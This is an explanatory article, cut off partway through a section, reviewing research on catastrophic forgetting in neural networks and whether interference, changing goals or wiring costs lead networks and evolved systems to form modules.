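# Catastrophic forgetting as a cause of modular structure in neural networks

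## What is catastrophic interference, and why might it favour modules?

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. To train the network, a program shows it examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the rapid loss of a network's ability to do an earlier task when it trains on a later one. This happens even when the network has ample capacity for both tasks, because training on the later task changes some of the weights that the network uses for the earlier one.

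If each task had its own part of the network, learning one task would not disrupt the others. Networks with such parts are modular. Brains also seem to be modular to some degree, and biologists have long asked why. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, suggested that modules in animal brains might have the benefit of reducing catastrophic forgetting. The stronger claim, that forgetting helps cause modules to form, is much harder to establish.

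### The first demonstrations

In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen reported teaching a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that the network first learned the seventeen "ones" facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) perfectly, then trained on the seventeen "twos" facts alone. Within five learning trials, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right.

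This forgetting is called "catastrophic" by comparison with people, who forget more gradually. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The old pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen imitated that experiment more closely with a network, and the old pairs disappeared as abruptly as the sums had. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in a series of memory models. He also found that further learning could make the models worse at telling studied items from unstudied ones.

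Under these strict early scores, a pattern counted as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring how long the network took to relearn the old material instead. Relearning was often very quick, so the network had lost less of its knowledge than the scores implied. French notes that later work found cases of more thorough forgetting.

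The same ambiguity turns up in language models. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained three small language models to label the sentiment of film reviews and then to label news stories by topic. In all 18 runs the model gave less probability to the old answer words, yet in 16 of them it got better at choosing between those words. In three runs of a model called Pythia, accuracy on the old task fell to zero when the model could answer with any word, but it still picked the right one of the two old answers 63%, 78% and 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the run at 63% had kept rather little, but the zero score understated what the model had kept in all three.

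McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff attributed catastrophic interference to the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise and cope with degraded input. French argued more specifically that the cause was overlap, meaning that two patterns interfere to the extent that they activate the same hidden units (the units between input and output). To test this, he changed the learning rule so that each pattern strongly activated only a few hidden units. Forgetting fell significantly, provided there were not too many patterns to learn, but this kind of sparse coding also worsens generalisation to new examples. Overlap is not always harmful. McRae and Hetherington found that in highly regular domains, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered catastrophic interference, presumably because the new examples resembled the old ones and needed much the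 same weights.

### How a step on one task changes another

The *loss* on a task is a number for how wrong the network's answers are. Its *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts from the weights a small multiple η (the step size) of the gradient. Suppose the network has learned task A and now takes one such step on task B. To a first approximation,

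change in A's loss ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

where the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two entries for each weight, then add up the results. If the product is positive, the two tasks want the weights to move in broadly the same direction, and practice on B improves A. If it is negative, practice on B makes A worse. If it is zero, A does not notice.

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, called the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. Both require weights shared between tasks. Sharing fewer weights therefore reduces the risk of interference but also the opportunity for transfer, and this lost opportunity is the basic objection to separating everything.

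The rule predicts forgetting fairly well in language models of ordinary design. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained each model on exam questions it had got wrong, then measured forgetting among the questions it had previously answered correctly. Of those with a negative dot product, they compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model forgot 38% of the questions in the most negative third and none in the least negative third. Most of the twenty comparisons show a similar pattern. One exception is a LLaMA 3.2 model tested on medical questions, which forgot 12.6% of the most negative third and 11.1% of the least negative third.

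### A worked example

The smallest network that can show catastrophic interference is one linear unit with two inputs and two weights. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0). Gradient descent moves the weights along the direction of the input until they reach (1, 0).

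Task B is to output −1 for the input (0.6, 0.8). The unit currently outputs 0.6, so its output must fall by 1.6. Gradient descent subtracts 1.6 times the input from the weights, which leaves them at (0.04, −1.28). The unit's output for B is now correct, but its output for A, which depends only on the first weight, has fallen from 1 to 0.04.

Now change the inputs and keep the targets. Let A's input be (0.8, 0.6) and B's be (−0.6, 0.8).

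| Inputs | Stage | Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | after A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Overlapping | after B | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Non-overlapping | after A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0 |
| Non-overlapping | after B | (1.4, −0.2) | 1 | −1 |

In the non-overlapping case, learning B substantially changes both weights that A depends on. A's answer remains 1 because the two changes cancel on A's input. They cancel because learning B moves the weights along B's input, which is at right angles to A's (their dot product is zero).

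Giving each task its own weight, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), would have protected A just as well. The non-overlapping pair is the same arrangement rotated by about 37 degrees. So interference favours directions that do not overlap, and separate neurons are only one way to get them.

Both halves of that statement also hold for larger networks. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) splits the dot product of the two gradients into a sum over blocks of weights. If A and B use disjoint blocks, one factor in every term is zero, so the first-order damage disappears. For the other half, *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a method that leaves every neuron available to every task. Changing a layer's weights by ΔW changes its response to an old input x by ΔW times x. The method keeps that product near zero by restricting new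 updates to directions at right angles to the old inputs.

Yang and colleagues found another way to protect old knowledge without modules. They calculated each weight's contribution to the dot product and froze the weights whose contribution was negative, typically between half and three quarters of the total. A 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model then learned the same 168 new MMLU questions as under ordinary training, but forgot none of the old ones, compared with 188 before. The method required full access to the old questions, which a network learning in sequence normally lacks.

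### Where the simple rule falls short

In the worked example, the answer to A is exactly right when training on B begins, so A's gradient is zero and the first-order rule predicts no damage. The first step still harms A through the next term of the approximation, which grows with the square of the step. With η = 0.1, that step takes A's answer from 1 to 0.904. A's gradient is then nonzero and points against B's, so from the second step onward the rule correctly predicts that A will get worse.

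In a well-trained deep network, this second-order term accounts for most of the forgetting early on. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, looked at the directions in which the old task's loss curves most steeply, where a small movement does the most harm. These directions are rare, so a random change of the same size as the training update would almost entirely miss them and cause negligible forgetting. But when the network trained on a new task, nearly 10% of the update fell along the steepest 0.06% of directions, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text.

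Their explanation is that training on the old task leaves the weight matrices close to low rank, so they pass signals mainly along a few directions. The old task's sensitive directions and the new task's gradients then lie in the same small space. The proof covers deep networks without nonlinearities, though the measurements cover ordinary ones. If the explanation is right, deep networks themselves create overlap between tasks, so tasks can overlap even when their data is unrelated.

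Most large models are also trained with optimisers such as Adam, which add a fading average of earlier gradients, known as momentum, to the current one. The rule therefore has to use the step that the optimiser actually takes, which can reverse its prediction. In all 13 runs that Ruscio and colleagues replayed step by step, the current gradient on balance protected the probability of the old answers, while the accumulated older gradients lowered it.

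### Interference at the same time and in sequence

Tasks can also interfere with each other when a network learns them together. *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) describes a hidden unit that serves two outputs and so receives conflicting signals about how to change its incoming weights. Bullinaria calls this simultaneous interference, or crosstalk, "spatial interference" and calls forgetting "temporal interference".

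The linear unit shows the difference between training on both overlapping tasks at once and training on one after the other. Weights of (1, −2) answer both tasks perfectly, giving 1 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for the input (0.6, 0.8). A unit that trains on both tasks at once will find these weights. The gradients conflict along the way (at the start their dot product is −0.6), and the unit learns at two fifths of the speed it would with non-overlapping inputs, but it ends up learning both tasks fully. If the same unit trains on A and then on B, it loses almost everything it learned about A, even though only the order of training has changed.

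French describes something similar in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again took as long to adjust to the second change as to the first. French suggests that the 8-second training may have wiped out the original learning, but this is only one reasonable interpretation. Rats that had learned both delays concurrently could later switch quickly between them.

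Separate modules would reduce both crosstalk and forgetting, so evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. A network that learns all its tasks together has no earlier task to forget, so if modules appear in it, crosstalk may have favoured them but forgetting cannot have.

### What counts as a module

*Structural modularity* is the division of a network's connections into groups that are dense inside and sparse between. The usual measure is the Q score, which compares the connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, give the version for directed connections:

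Q = (1/m) × Σ [A(i, j) − kin(i) × kout(j) / m]

The sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j in the same group. A(i, j) is the strength of the connection between them, kin and kout are the total strengths of the connections into and out of a neuron, and m is the total connection strength in the network. The subtracted term is the average connection strength the pair would have if connections were placed at random.

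Suppose a network consists of two triangles joined by a single edge, and each triangle is treated as a group. Six of the seven edges lie inside a triangle. Each triangle has half of all the edge ends, so chance alone would put a quarter of the edges inside each one, or half in total. Q is therefore 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one group gives a Q of zero. In practice, an algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest Q and usually finds one above zero even in a random network, so a Q score is most informative alongside that of a comparable control.

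Q describes only a network's wiring. *Functional specialisation* is the degree to which a part of a network serves some tasks and not others, and researchers assess it by looking at the part's activity or removing the part. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two modules of 25 neurons each, showed each module a different handwritten digit, and set a task whose answer depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even. Ideally, the modules needed to exchange only one bit. They measured specialisation by trying to identify each digit from each module's activity, by silencing a module, and by checking how a module's activity varied when one digit changed and the other stayed fixed.

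With two equal modules of this kind, Q cannot exceed 0.5. At 0.4, about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules is present, and most people would call such a network very modular. Yet even above 0.4 the modules specialised only weakly, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. This is a toy network, but it is enough to show that function cannot be inferred from wiring alone. A high Q does not show that each task has its own part of the network, which protection from forgetting would require.

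In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) distinguish two kinds of modularity, using the example of a shopper choosing bananas either for a snack now or for tomorrow. With *explicit modularity*, different tasks use different neurons, so some are active only when the shopper wants a snack and others only when buying for tomorrow. With *implicit modularity*, the same neurons serve both purposes, but the activity for each stays in its own subspace, a separate set of directions in the joint activity of all the neurons. Johnston and Fusi describe the implicit kind as a rotated version of the explicit kind, much as the non-overlapping inputs in the worked example above were a rotated version of one weight per task. Explicit modularity implies implicit modularity, but the reverse is not always true.

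Someone who records neurons one at a time, or who computes Q from the wiring, can miss implicit modules altogether. Whether to call them modules is partly a matter of taste. The 2026 revision of the same work, *When and why modular representations emerge*, treats subspaces at right angles as distinct modules. The two kinds of module can protect equally well against interference, so a network under pressure to forget less may develop the implicit kind, which has no visible parts.

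### Two claims, and the missing signal

The claim that modules reduce forgetting is about what modules do once they exist. The gradient rule makes it plausible, provided that learning B doesn't change A's module. Wiring alone may not ensure that. Ellefsen and colleagues relied on neuromodulation, in which signals inside a network turn learning up or down at particular connections.

Even if modules would reduce forgetting, it does not follow that forgetting produces modules. When a network trains on task B alone, every update comes from B's gradient. The calculation does not include performance on task A, so training does not favour changes that would preserve it. *Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning with Dynamic Gradient Guidance* (2025) attributes catastrophic forgetting to this absence of the old task's gradient. Ordinary training does not drift towards modules by itself either. Bullinaria,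 summarising earlier simulations, reports that standard gradient descent tends to spread processing across the whole hidden layer.

Forgetting can shape a network's structure only if the loss of A affects whatever process sets that structure. This could happen through selection across lifetimes. If networks differ in their wiring, and those that forget leave fewer offspring, evolution can favour wiring that protects old skills, even though no single network learns to protect them. Ellefsen and colleagues simulated a world in which the same summer foods returned after each winter, and agents that forgot about them left fewer offspring.

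A penalty during training could also carry a trace of task A into the training on B, depending on what it penalises. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, does this by penalising changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. A connection cost, which penalises the number or length of connections, carries no such trace, but it can still produce modules. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* reports four distinct modules in a network that learned to recognise human activities under a wiring cost, and no such modules when task performance was the only goal. Silencing a module impaired recognition of some activities much more than others, so the modules were functional as well as structural. The wiring cost produced these modules, and forgetting played no part.

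Replay restores A's gradient directly by mixing earlier data, or a substitute for it, into later training. Riemer and colleagues added a term to replay that rewards agreement between the gradients of different examples. In principle, this encourages a network to share weights where its tasks agree and use separate weights where they conflict, which comes close to rewarding modules directly where they are needed.

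Training may also return to the old task. Suppose the linear unit trains on the overlapping tasks in the order A, B, A, B, A, B, mastering each before it moves on. Its output for A is 0.04 after the first round of B, 0.65 after the second and 0.88 after the third. The unit forgets less each time, although it has no modules and is too small to form any, because its two weights are approaching (1, −2), the values that solve both tasks. So even where forgetting exerts pressure, it pushes only towards weights that keep both tasks. In a network large enough to allow several solutions, something else would have to make separate neurons easier to reach than a shared solution or a pair of separate directions.

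## Do modules evolve when tasks compete or keep changing?

Evolution can select a network's wiring as well as its weights, so it might more easily produce networks that use separate neurons for different tasks. Before Ellefsen and colleagues simulated forgetting, researchers had already evolved some networks that had to learn two tasks at the same time and others whose goal changed every so many generations. Modules evolved under both pressures, but not reliably. Limiting connections has produced modules more reliably than either pressure.

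### Two tasks at the same time

Primates identify objects in one visual pathway and locate them in another. Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are "What" and "Where" Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, asked whether the same division helps a neural network. Their network's input was a "retina" of 5 × 5 cells, each on or off. One of nine patterns, each with five lit cells inside a 3 × 3 square, appeared in one of nine positions, which gives 81 images. Nine output units represented the pattern's identity ("what") and nine others its position ("where"). In the non-modular version, all 18 hidden units fed both sets of outputs. In the modular version, some fed only the "what" outputs and the rest only the "where" outputs.

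The modular networks learned more easily. Every image trained both tasks at once, so the benefit came from less simultaneous interference.

Rueckl and colleagues drew the modules by hand. In 1991 Jacobs, Jordan and Barto built a system that divided the two tasks for itself. It consisted of several "expert" networks and a gating network that set how much each expert contributed to the answer. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, describe a refined version. The gate gives each expert i a weight gᵢ, and the weights add up to one. After each example, the program works out each expert's share of the credit:

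creditᵢ = gᵢ × exp(−dᵢ/2) / Σⱼ gⱼ × exp(−dⱼ/2)

Here dᵢ is the squared distance between expert i's answer and the correct one, divided by a scaling constant. Each expert then corrects its own error in proportion to its credit, and the gate moves each gᵢ towards that expert's credit. If two experts start with equal weights and their squared distances from the correct answer are 1 and 2, the first gets 62% of the credit and the second 38%. The first learns more from the example, so it does better on the next similar one and gets an even larger share of the credit. Eventually it handles nearly all such examples, and they barely change the other expert.

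The system performed the "what" and "where" tasks one at a time, and the gate received only a label for the current task. One expert had 36 hidden units, one had 18 and one had none. The "where" task is simple enough for a network without hidden units, and in every simulation the expert without them learned it, while one of the larger experts learned "what". In another test, six experts learned to move a robot arm carrying different loads. The gate received the load's identity but not its mass, yet competition among the experts grouped loads that needed similar control, such as light, medium and heavy ones.

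These experts were separate networks from the start, so the experiments show how tasks can be allocated to existing modules but don't explain why a system would have modules at all. Bullinaria later removed the built-in bias towards modules from gated systems and let evolution set all their parameters. Whether modules appeared depended on the learning rule, as Bullinaria had already found in ordinary networks.

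### The learning rule decides

In those earlier simulations, from 2001, Bullinaria let evolution determine how many of the 18 hidden units served "what", "where" or both. The 200 networks in the population learned the 81 images by reducing the squared differences between their outputs and the targets. As networks bred and died, their offspring inherited the architecture and learning settings but not the learned weights. The population began non-modular and quickly evolved until almost no hidden unit served both tasks.

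Bullinaria then replaced squared error with cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong answers much more heavily. A completely non-modular design evolved, and it learned clearly better than the modular one had. Doubling the hidden units to 36 made little difference to the cross-entropy result but made the squared-error result erratic. Modules evolved only sometimes, many populations ended up mixed, and even a different random seed could change the outcome.

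Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, traced the difference to how each rule corrects a bad mistake. The output units squash their input into the range from 0 to 1. Under squared error, the correction for an output o with target t is proportional to

(t − o) × o × (1 − o)

The product o × (1 − o) is the slope of the squashing function, and it is nearly zero when the output is close to 0 or 1, even if the output is wrong. Under squared error, the correction for an output of 0.99 with a target of 0 is therefore only about 0.01. Under cross-entropy the slope cancels out, and the correction is 0.99, about a hundred times as large. When two tasks share hidden units, learning one can push an output for the other to the wrong extreme. A network trained with squared error is slow to correct that output, so it benefits from keeping the tasks apart. With cross-entropy,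 the network corrects the output quickly and can benefit from the extra connections that sharing allows.

If this explanation is right, fixing the vanishing slope should remove the advantage of modules even without switching to cross-entropy. Bullinaria tested this by adding 0.1 to the slope.

| Learning rule | Learning speed | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets 0 and 1 | slowest | modular |
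| Squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9 | slow | modular |
| Squared error with 0.1 added to the slope | nearly the fastest | non-modular |
| Cross-entropy | fastest | non-modular |

The learning rule affected learning speed more than the architecture did. When Bullinaria also let the rule evolve, as a mixture of squared error and cross-entropy, it became almost pure cross-entropy and the networks stayed non-modular. This held from 9 hidden units, about the minimum for the task, up to 1,000. Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint had similarly found in 2002 that requiring fast learning strengthened selection for modules under squared error, but they could not reproduce this with cross-entropy.

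Interference therefore produced the modules in the first simulation, but only because the networks learned by a poor rule. Bullinaria points out in *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity* that brains may have evolved learning rules that avoid it, in which case interference would not explain their modules.

### Too few connections to share

In 2006, in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, and at greater length in 2007, Bullinaria revised the 2001 conclusion that such simulations could not yet support reliable claims about brains. One reason for the revision was that the task had become more realistic. Each network saw a stream of new points, each described by two numbers, and had to classify every point in two ways rather than memorise 81 images. Bullinaria's example is judging whether an animal is good to eat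 and whether it is dangerous. The sooner a network correctly classified a whole block of 400 new points before training on them, the fitter it was.

With one pair of these tasks, the networks evolved to share all their hidden units. With another pair they evolved separate modules, even though every connection was available and the learning rule was free to evolve. So interference can favour modules without the handicap of squared error, but only for some tasks. Whether modules evolve depends on how the two classifications overlap, how hard each is and how complicated their boundaries are, among other things, and Bullinaria found no general rule for predicting the result.

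Capping the number of connections mattered more. Wiring takes up space in a brain, so each neuron can connect to only a small fraction of the others. Bullinaria gave the "what" and "where" networks 72 hidden units and allowed them only a fraction of the possible connections between layers. As that fraction fell from 1 to one half, the number of shared hidden units fell almost in a straight line to zero, and it stayed near zero for every lower value.

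Arithmetic accounts for the straight line. A hidden unit that serves both tasks connects to all 18 outputs, and a unit that serves one task connects to nine. If a fraction s of the units serve both tasks, the network uses (1 + s)/2 of its possible connections to the outputs. If the cap allows a fraction f of those connections, a network that meets it only by sharing fewer units must have s = 2f − 1, which is 100% sharing at full connectivity, 50% when f is three quarters and none when f is one half. The networks roughly followed this line rather than keeping their shared units and dropping connections at random, so the connections that crossed between tasks were the least useful.

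When connectivity was below one half, modules evolved for every pair of tasks that Bullinaria tried, including the pair for which unrestricted networks shared everything. Connectivity in real brains is well below one half, and Bullinaria concluded that learning advantages could explain brain modules after all, once the models included this physical limit. For the "what" and "where" tasks, modules evolved because connections were sparse. With all connections available and a good learning rule, no modules evolved. Interference probably helped determine which connections were lost.

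This explanation holds only if evolution cannot easily escape the limit on connections. Networks learned faster with more connections, so evolution would have raised the cap if it had controlled it. The result is also limited by the genes, which could encode only one kind of structure, in which blocks of hidden units served one task or both, so the only alternative to modules was random thinning of connections.

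### Goals that change between generations

In 2005 Kashtan and Alon suggested that modules might evolve because the environment keeps changing. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks by mutation and selection, without learning during a lifetime. For example, a circuit had to determine whether exactly one of X and Y was true *and* exactly one of Z and W was true. Some generations later, the "and" between the two parts became "or". The neural networks received input from a retina four pixels wide and two high, and the goal alternated between detecting target patterns on the left *and* right and detecting one on the left *or* right. Such goals are called modularly varying because the overall question changes while the subproblems stay the same.

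A network can make this switch easily if it has one unit that detects targets on the left and another that detects them on the right. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes a version of the retina task in which eight of the sixteen possible patterns on each side count as targets. "And" is then true of 64 of the 256 possible images, and "or" is true of 192, so a network that answers "and" perfectly gets 128 images wrong as soon as the goal changes to "or". If the two units have outputs l and r, each +1 for a target and −1 otherwise, the final unit can compute "and" by checking whether l + r − 1 is positive, and "or" by checking whether l + r + 1 is positive. Changing that one number from −1 to +1 therefore corrects all 128 errors.

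A network that mixes the pixels in some other way may need several changes at once, which mutation rarely produces. If each change occurs in one offspring in a thousand, two independent changes occur together in one in a million. Lineages with separate detectors should therefore recover first after each switch and leave more descendants.

Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) summarise the results in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*. Under a fixed goal, neither the circuits nor the neural networks became modular, and systems that started out modular quickly lost their modules. Goals that varied modularly produced modules and sped up evolution. Randomly varying goals produced no modules and sped up evolution less.

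Modules disappear under a fixed goal because they are rare and usually not quite the best solution. A modular network has many places where a new connection between modules could form, and according to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, one of those connections nearly always improves fitness. In that work, Kashtan and colleagues reproduced the effect of changing goals with equations. Their network is a table of numbers, A, that multiplies its inputs to give its outputs, and its fitness is

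F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²

F₀ is a constant. The middle term is a small penalty on the size of the connections. The last term penalises wrong answers, where V holds the inputs and U holds the desired outputs.

The smallest case has one output, with weights a and b on two inputs. The first goal is to answer 1 to the input (1, 1). Any weights that add up to 1 will do, and the penalty on connections favours the most even split, close to (½, ½). The second goal is to answer 1 to the input (1, −1), for which the penalty favours weights close to (½, −½). If the goals alternate faster than the weights can follow, the best weights are close to (1, 0), which satisfy both goals and ignore the second input. The same penalty spreads the weights over both inputs when either goal is fixed, so in this model it is the changing goals that cause the second input to be ignored.

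A network in this example could be evolved on both goals at once and arrive at the same weights. But the retina goals "and" and "or" require different answers on 128 images, so no single set of weights can satisfy both, and selection favours networks that can change their answers quickly. Changing goals also differ from catastrophic forgetting in that a network gains nothing from still being able to answer "and" after a switch to "or". It benefits only from keeping the two detectors, which both goals need.

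Changing goals may explain some natural modules. For instance, bacteria that live in changeable environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks. But in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) point to the genes that lay out the body segments of fruit flies and other insects, which form a robust module that does much the same job across a wide range of species. It seems unlikely that demands on a fly's segments still fluctuate in the way needed to maintain this module. Ellefsen and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, also note that in simulations the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network.

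### A failed replication

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where small groups do AI safety research projects, tried to repeat the retina experiment because they wanted to know which pressures make a network divide into parts. A divided network is easier to study, because a researcher can work out what each part does. If a network's goals sat in a part of their own, someone might even be able to find and change them.

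Its networks evolved to be non-modular under both fixed and changing goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. However, the replication used a simpler selection method than the original and left out the logic circuits. Other researchers have also found modules with changing goals on the retina task, as the next experiment shows. The failed replication is therefore better evidence that the effect is fragile than that it doesn't exist.

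The team suspected that repetition was the problem. When the same two goals keep alternating, evolution can find a non-modular network in which a single change happens to turn "and" into "or". Such a network handles that switch at least as well as a modular one, and non-modular networks are far more numerous. The team proposed drawing each new goal at random, without reuse, from a large set with the same subproblems. A non-modular network tuned to one switch would be little use for the next, while a network with separate detectors would still have the parts it needed. But the team had not ruled out that its search simply could not find modular solutions, and it recognised that evolution might not be able to keep up with goals that never repeat.

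A reader of the proposal tried something similar with gradient training. The networks saw two handwritten digits side by side and learned to predict either their sum or a weighted sum whose weights kept changing. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the size of that activity. The change averaged 0.55 in networks trained on the changing sums and 0.68 in those trained on the fixed sum, which suggests that the changing goal kept the digits somewhat more separate. This is weak evidence, because there were only about four runs of each kind and the reader considered the measure unsatisfactory.

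For larger networks, it is not clear which goals share subproblems. The team called a change of goal modular if some network for the old goal and some network for the new one could differ in only one part. A critic replied that a large network can often do a task with about a tenth of its weights, so two solutions could differ only in that tenth, and every change of goal would count as modular.

### The cost of connections

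Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalized networks for their connections. They evolved networks for 25,000 generations on the "and" version of the retina task, in 50 trials with the penalty and 50 without. As in Kashtan and Alon's experiments, the networks did not learn during their lifetimes. The penalty was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, with the neurons placed to minimize that sum. It affected selection only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more.

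| Result (medians, except the percentage of networks) | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Networks with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not particularly favour modular ones. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. The left and right halves of the problem can be solved separately until the final step, so a network can reduce its connection cost by leaving out earlier connections between them.

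Networks were still modular (Q = 0.35) when Clune and colleagues scrambled the positions of the inputs, so the modules did not depend on the left-hand pixels being close together. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. The penalty also raised Q on a task that does not divide into parts (reporting whether any four pixels were on), though less than on the ordinary retina task. Even random networks tended to be more modular when their penalty was lower. Part of the rise in Q therefore comes from having fewer connections, whatever the network does. The separation of left and right inputs is better evidence that the modules matched the problem, but it appeared in only a little over half of the networks.

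On the same task, changing goals at the most favourable rate produced about as much modularity as the connection cost did with a fixed goal. Goals that changed too slowly produced less. Combining changing goals with the connection cost produced more modularity than either alone. As an explanation for modules in nature, the connection cost has the advantage of not requiring a particular pattern of environmental change. The evidence that organisms face such a cost is strongest for nervous systems and blood vessels, and weaker for gene networks.

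The last two rows of the table are relevant to the AI Safety Camp team's idea. Each network in those tests had evolved for one goal and then faced the other for the first time, so evolution could not have tuned it to the switch. The networks that had evolved under the connection cost adapted about 20 times as fast, but modularity may not be the only reason, because they also had fewer neurons and connections to adjust. Sparsity had produced the modules before the goal changed, and faster adaptation was a side effect.

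### Keeping an old pattern while gaining a new one

One of these experiments comes closer to the problem of forgetting, although it used gene networks. In Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, ten genes switch one another on and off until their activity settles into a stable pattern. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that produced one particular pattern. For another 1,500 generations, it favoured networks that produced both that pattern and a new one, each from its own starting conditions. Five genes had the same activity in both patterns, and the other five had to change. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to separate the genes whose activity stayed the same from those whose activity changed. In one example, Q rose from 0.18 to 0.39. Adding a third pattern increased modularity further.

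Modules evolved here because of a kind of interference that involves no learning. Suppose one gene is active in the first pattern and inactive in the second. Any effect it has on another gene then reverses between the patterns. If that other gene must stay the same, the connection helps in one pattern and hinders in the other, so selection tends to remove it.

This also explains why modularity did not rise when all ten genes had to change, even though the populations evolved to produce both patterns. Models of this kind usually represent active and inactive genes as +1 and −1. Reversing every gene then reverses every influence, so a network that holds one pattern generally holds its opposite too. The second pattern therefore adds no new requirements and creates no conflict for modules to relieve.

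The first pattern was introduced before the second, as in a sequence of tasks, but selection still depended on the first in every generation. The nearest equivalent in training is replay, where training on the old task continues alongside the new one. Alternating the patterns may not have the same effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a model of hosts and parasites in which the target patterns alternated, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest. That model differed in other ways, such as how it represented genes, so the alternation may not be the reason.

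The strength of this interference effect also depends on how sparse the network is. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that selecting for two patterns raised modularity more in gene networks with fewer connections.

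## Do evolved modular networks forget less?

Ellefsen and colleagues simulated seasons in which networks were rewarded for remembering. Kashtan and Alon's changing goals had no such reward. Ellefsen's networks learned during their lifetimes, and half of the populations also evolved under a connection cost. The networks in that half were somewhat more modular, performed much better and forgot a smaller share of what they learned. It is less clear that modules caused these improvements, and the experiment gives little support to the idea that forgetting produces modules.

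### Summer and winter foods

Each simulated organism meets four kinds of food a day, two nutritious and two poisonous, in random order, and either eats or ignores each one. A year has five days of summer and then five days of winter, when the four foods are different. The summer foods return the next year, and a lifetime lasts three years. The program randomly chooses which foods are poisonous for each lifetime, so evolution cannot build in the answers and can only produce networks that learn quickly and remember.

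An organism that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and one that never makes a mistake scores 1. Suppose an organism has to taste every food once each season but never repeats a mistake within the season. It scores 0.5 on the first day and 1 on the other four, which averages 0.90. If it also remembered earlier seasons, it would need to taste the foods only in the first summer and the first winter, and it would score about 0.97. So for an organism that already learns well within a season, perfect memory of earlier seasons adds about 0.07 to the score.

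The organism's brain is a network with ten inputs. Four represent the summer foods and four the winter foods. The other two fire after the organism eats something nutritious or something poisonous. The inputs are followed by three hidden layers of ten, four and two neurons, and then a single output. The organism eats if the output is positive. The network can have up to 150 connections.

Each population had 400 networks and evolved for 20,000 generations. Mutations could add, remove or move connections and change their strengths. In one arm, selection favoured performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with fewer connections, although this criterion counted only 75% of the time. When it counted every time, the networks did worse than those evolved without it. Each arm had 100 runs. Selection in both arms also favoured networks that behaved differently from the rest of their population,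 because evolution did not reliably find working networks otherwise.

### A gate on learning

The networks contain two kinds of neuron. Ordinary neurons pass on activity, while modulatory neurons control learning in the connections that lead into other neurons. Mutation can turn either kind into the other. The connection from neuron j to neuron i changes by

change in weight = η × mᵢ × aᵢ × aⱼ

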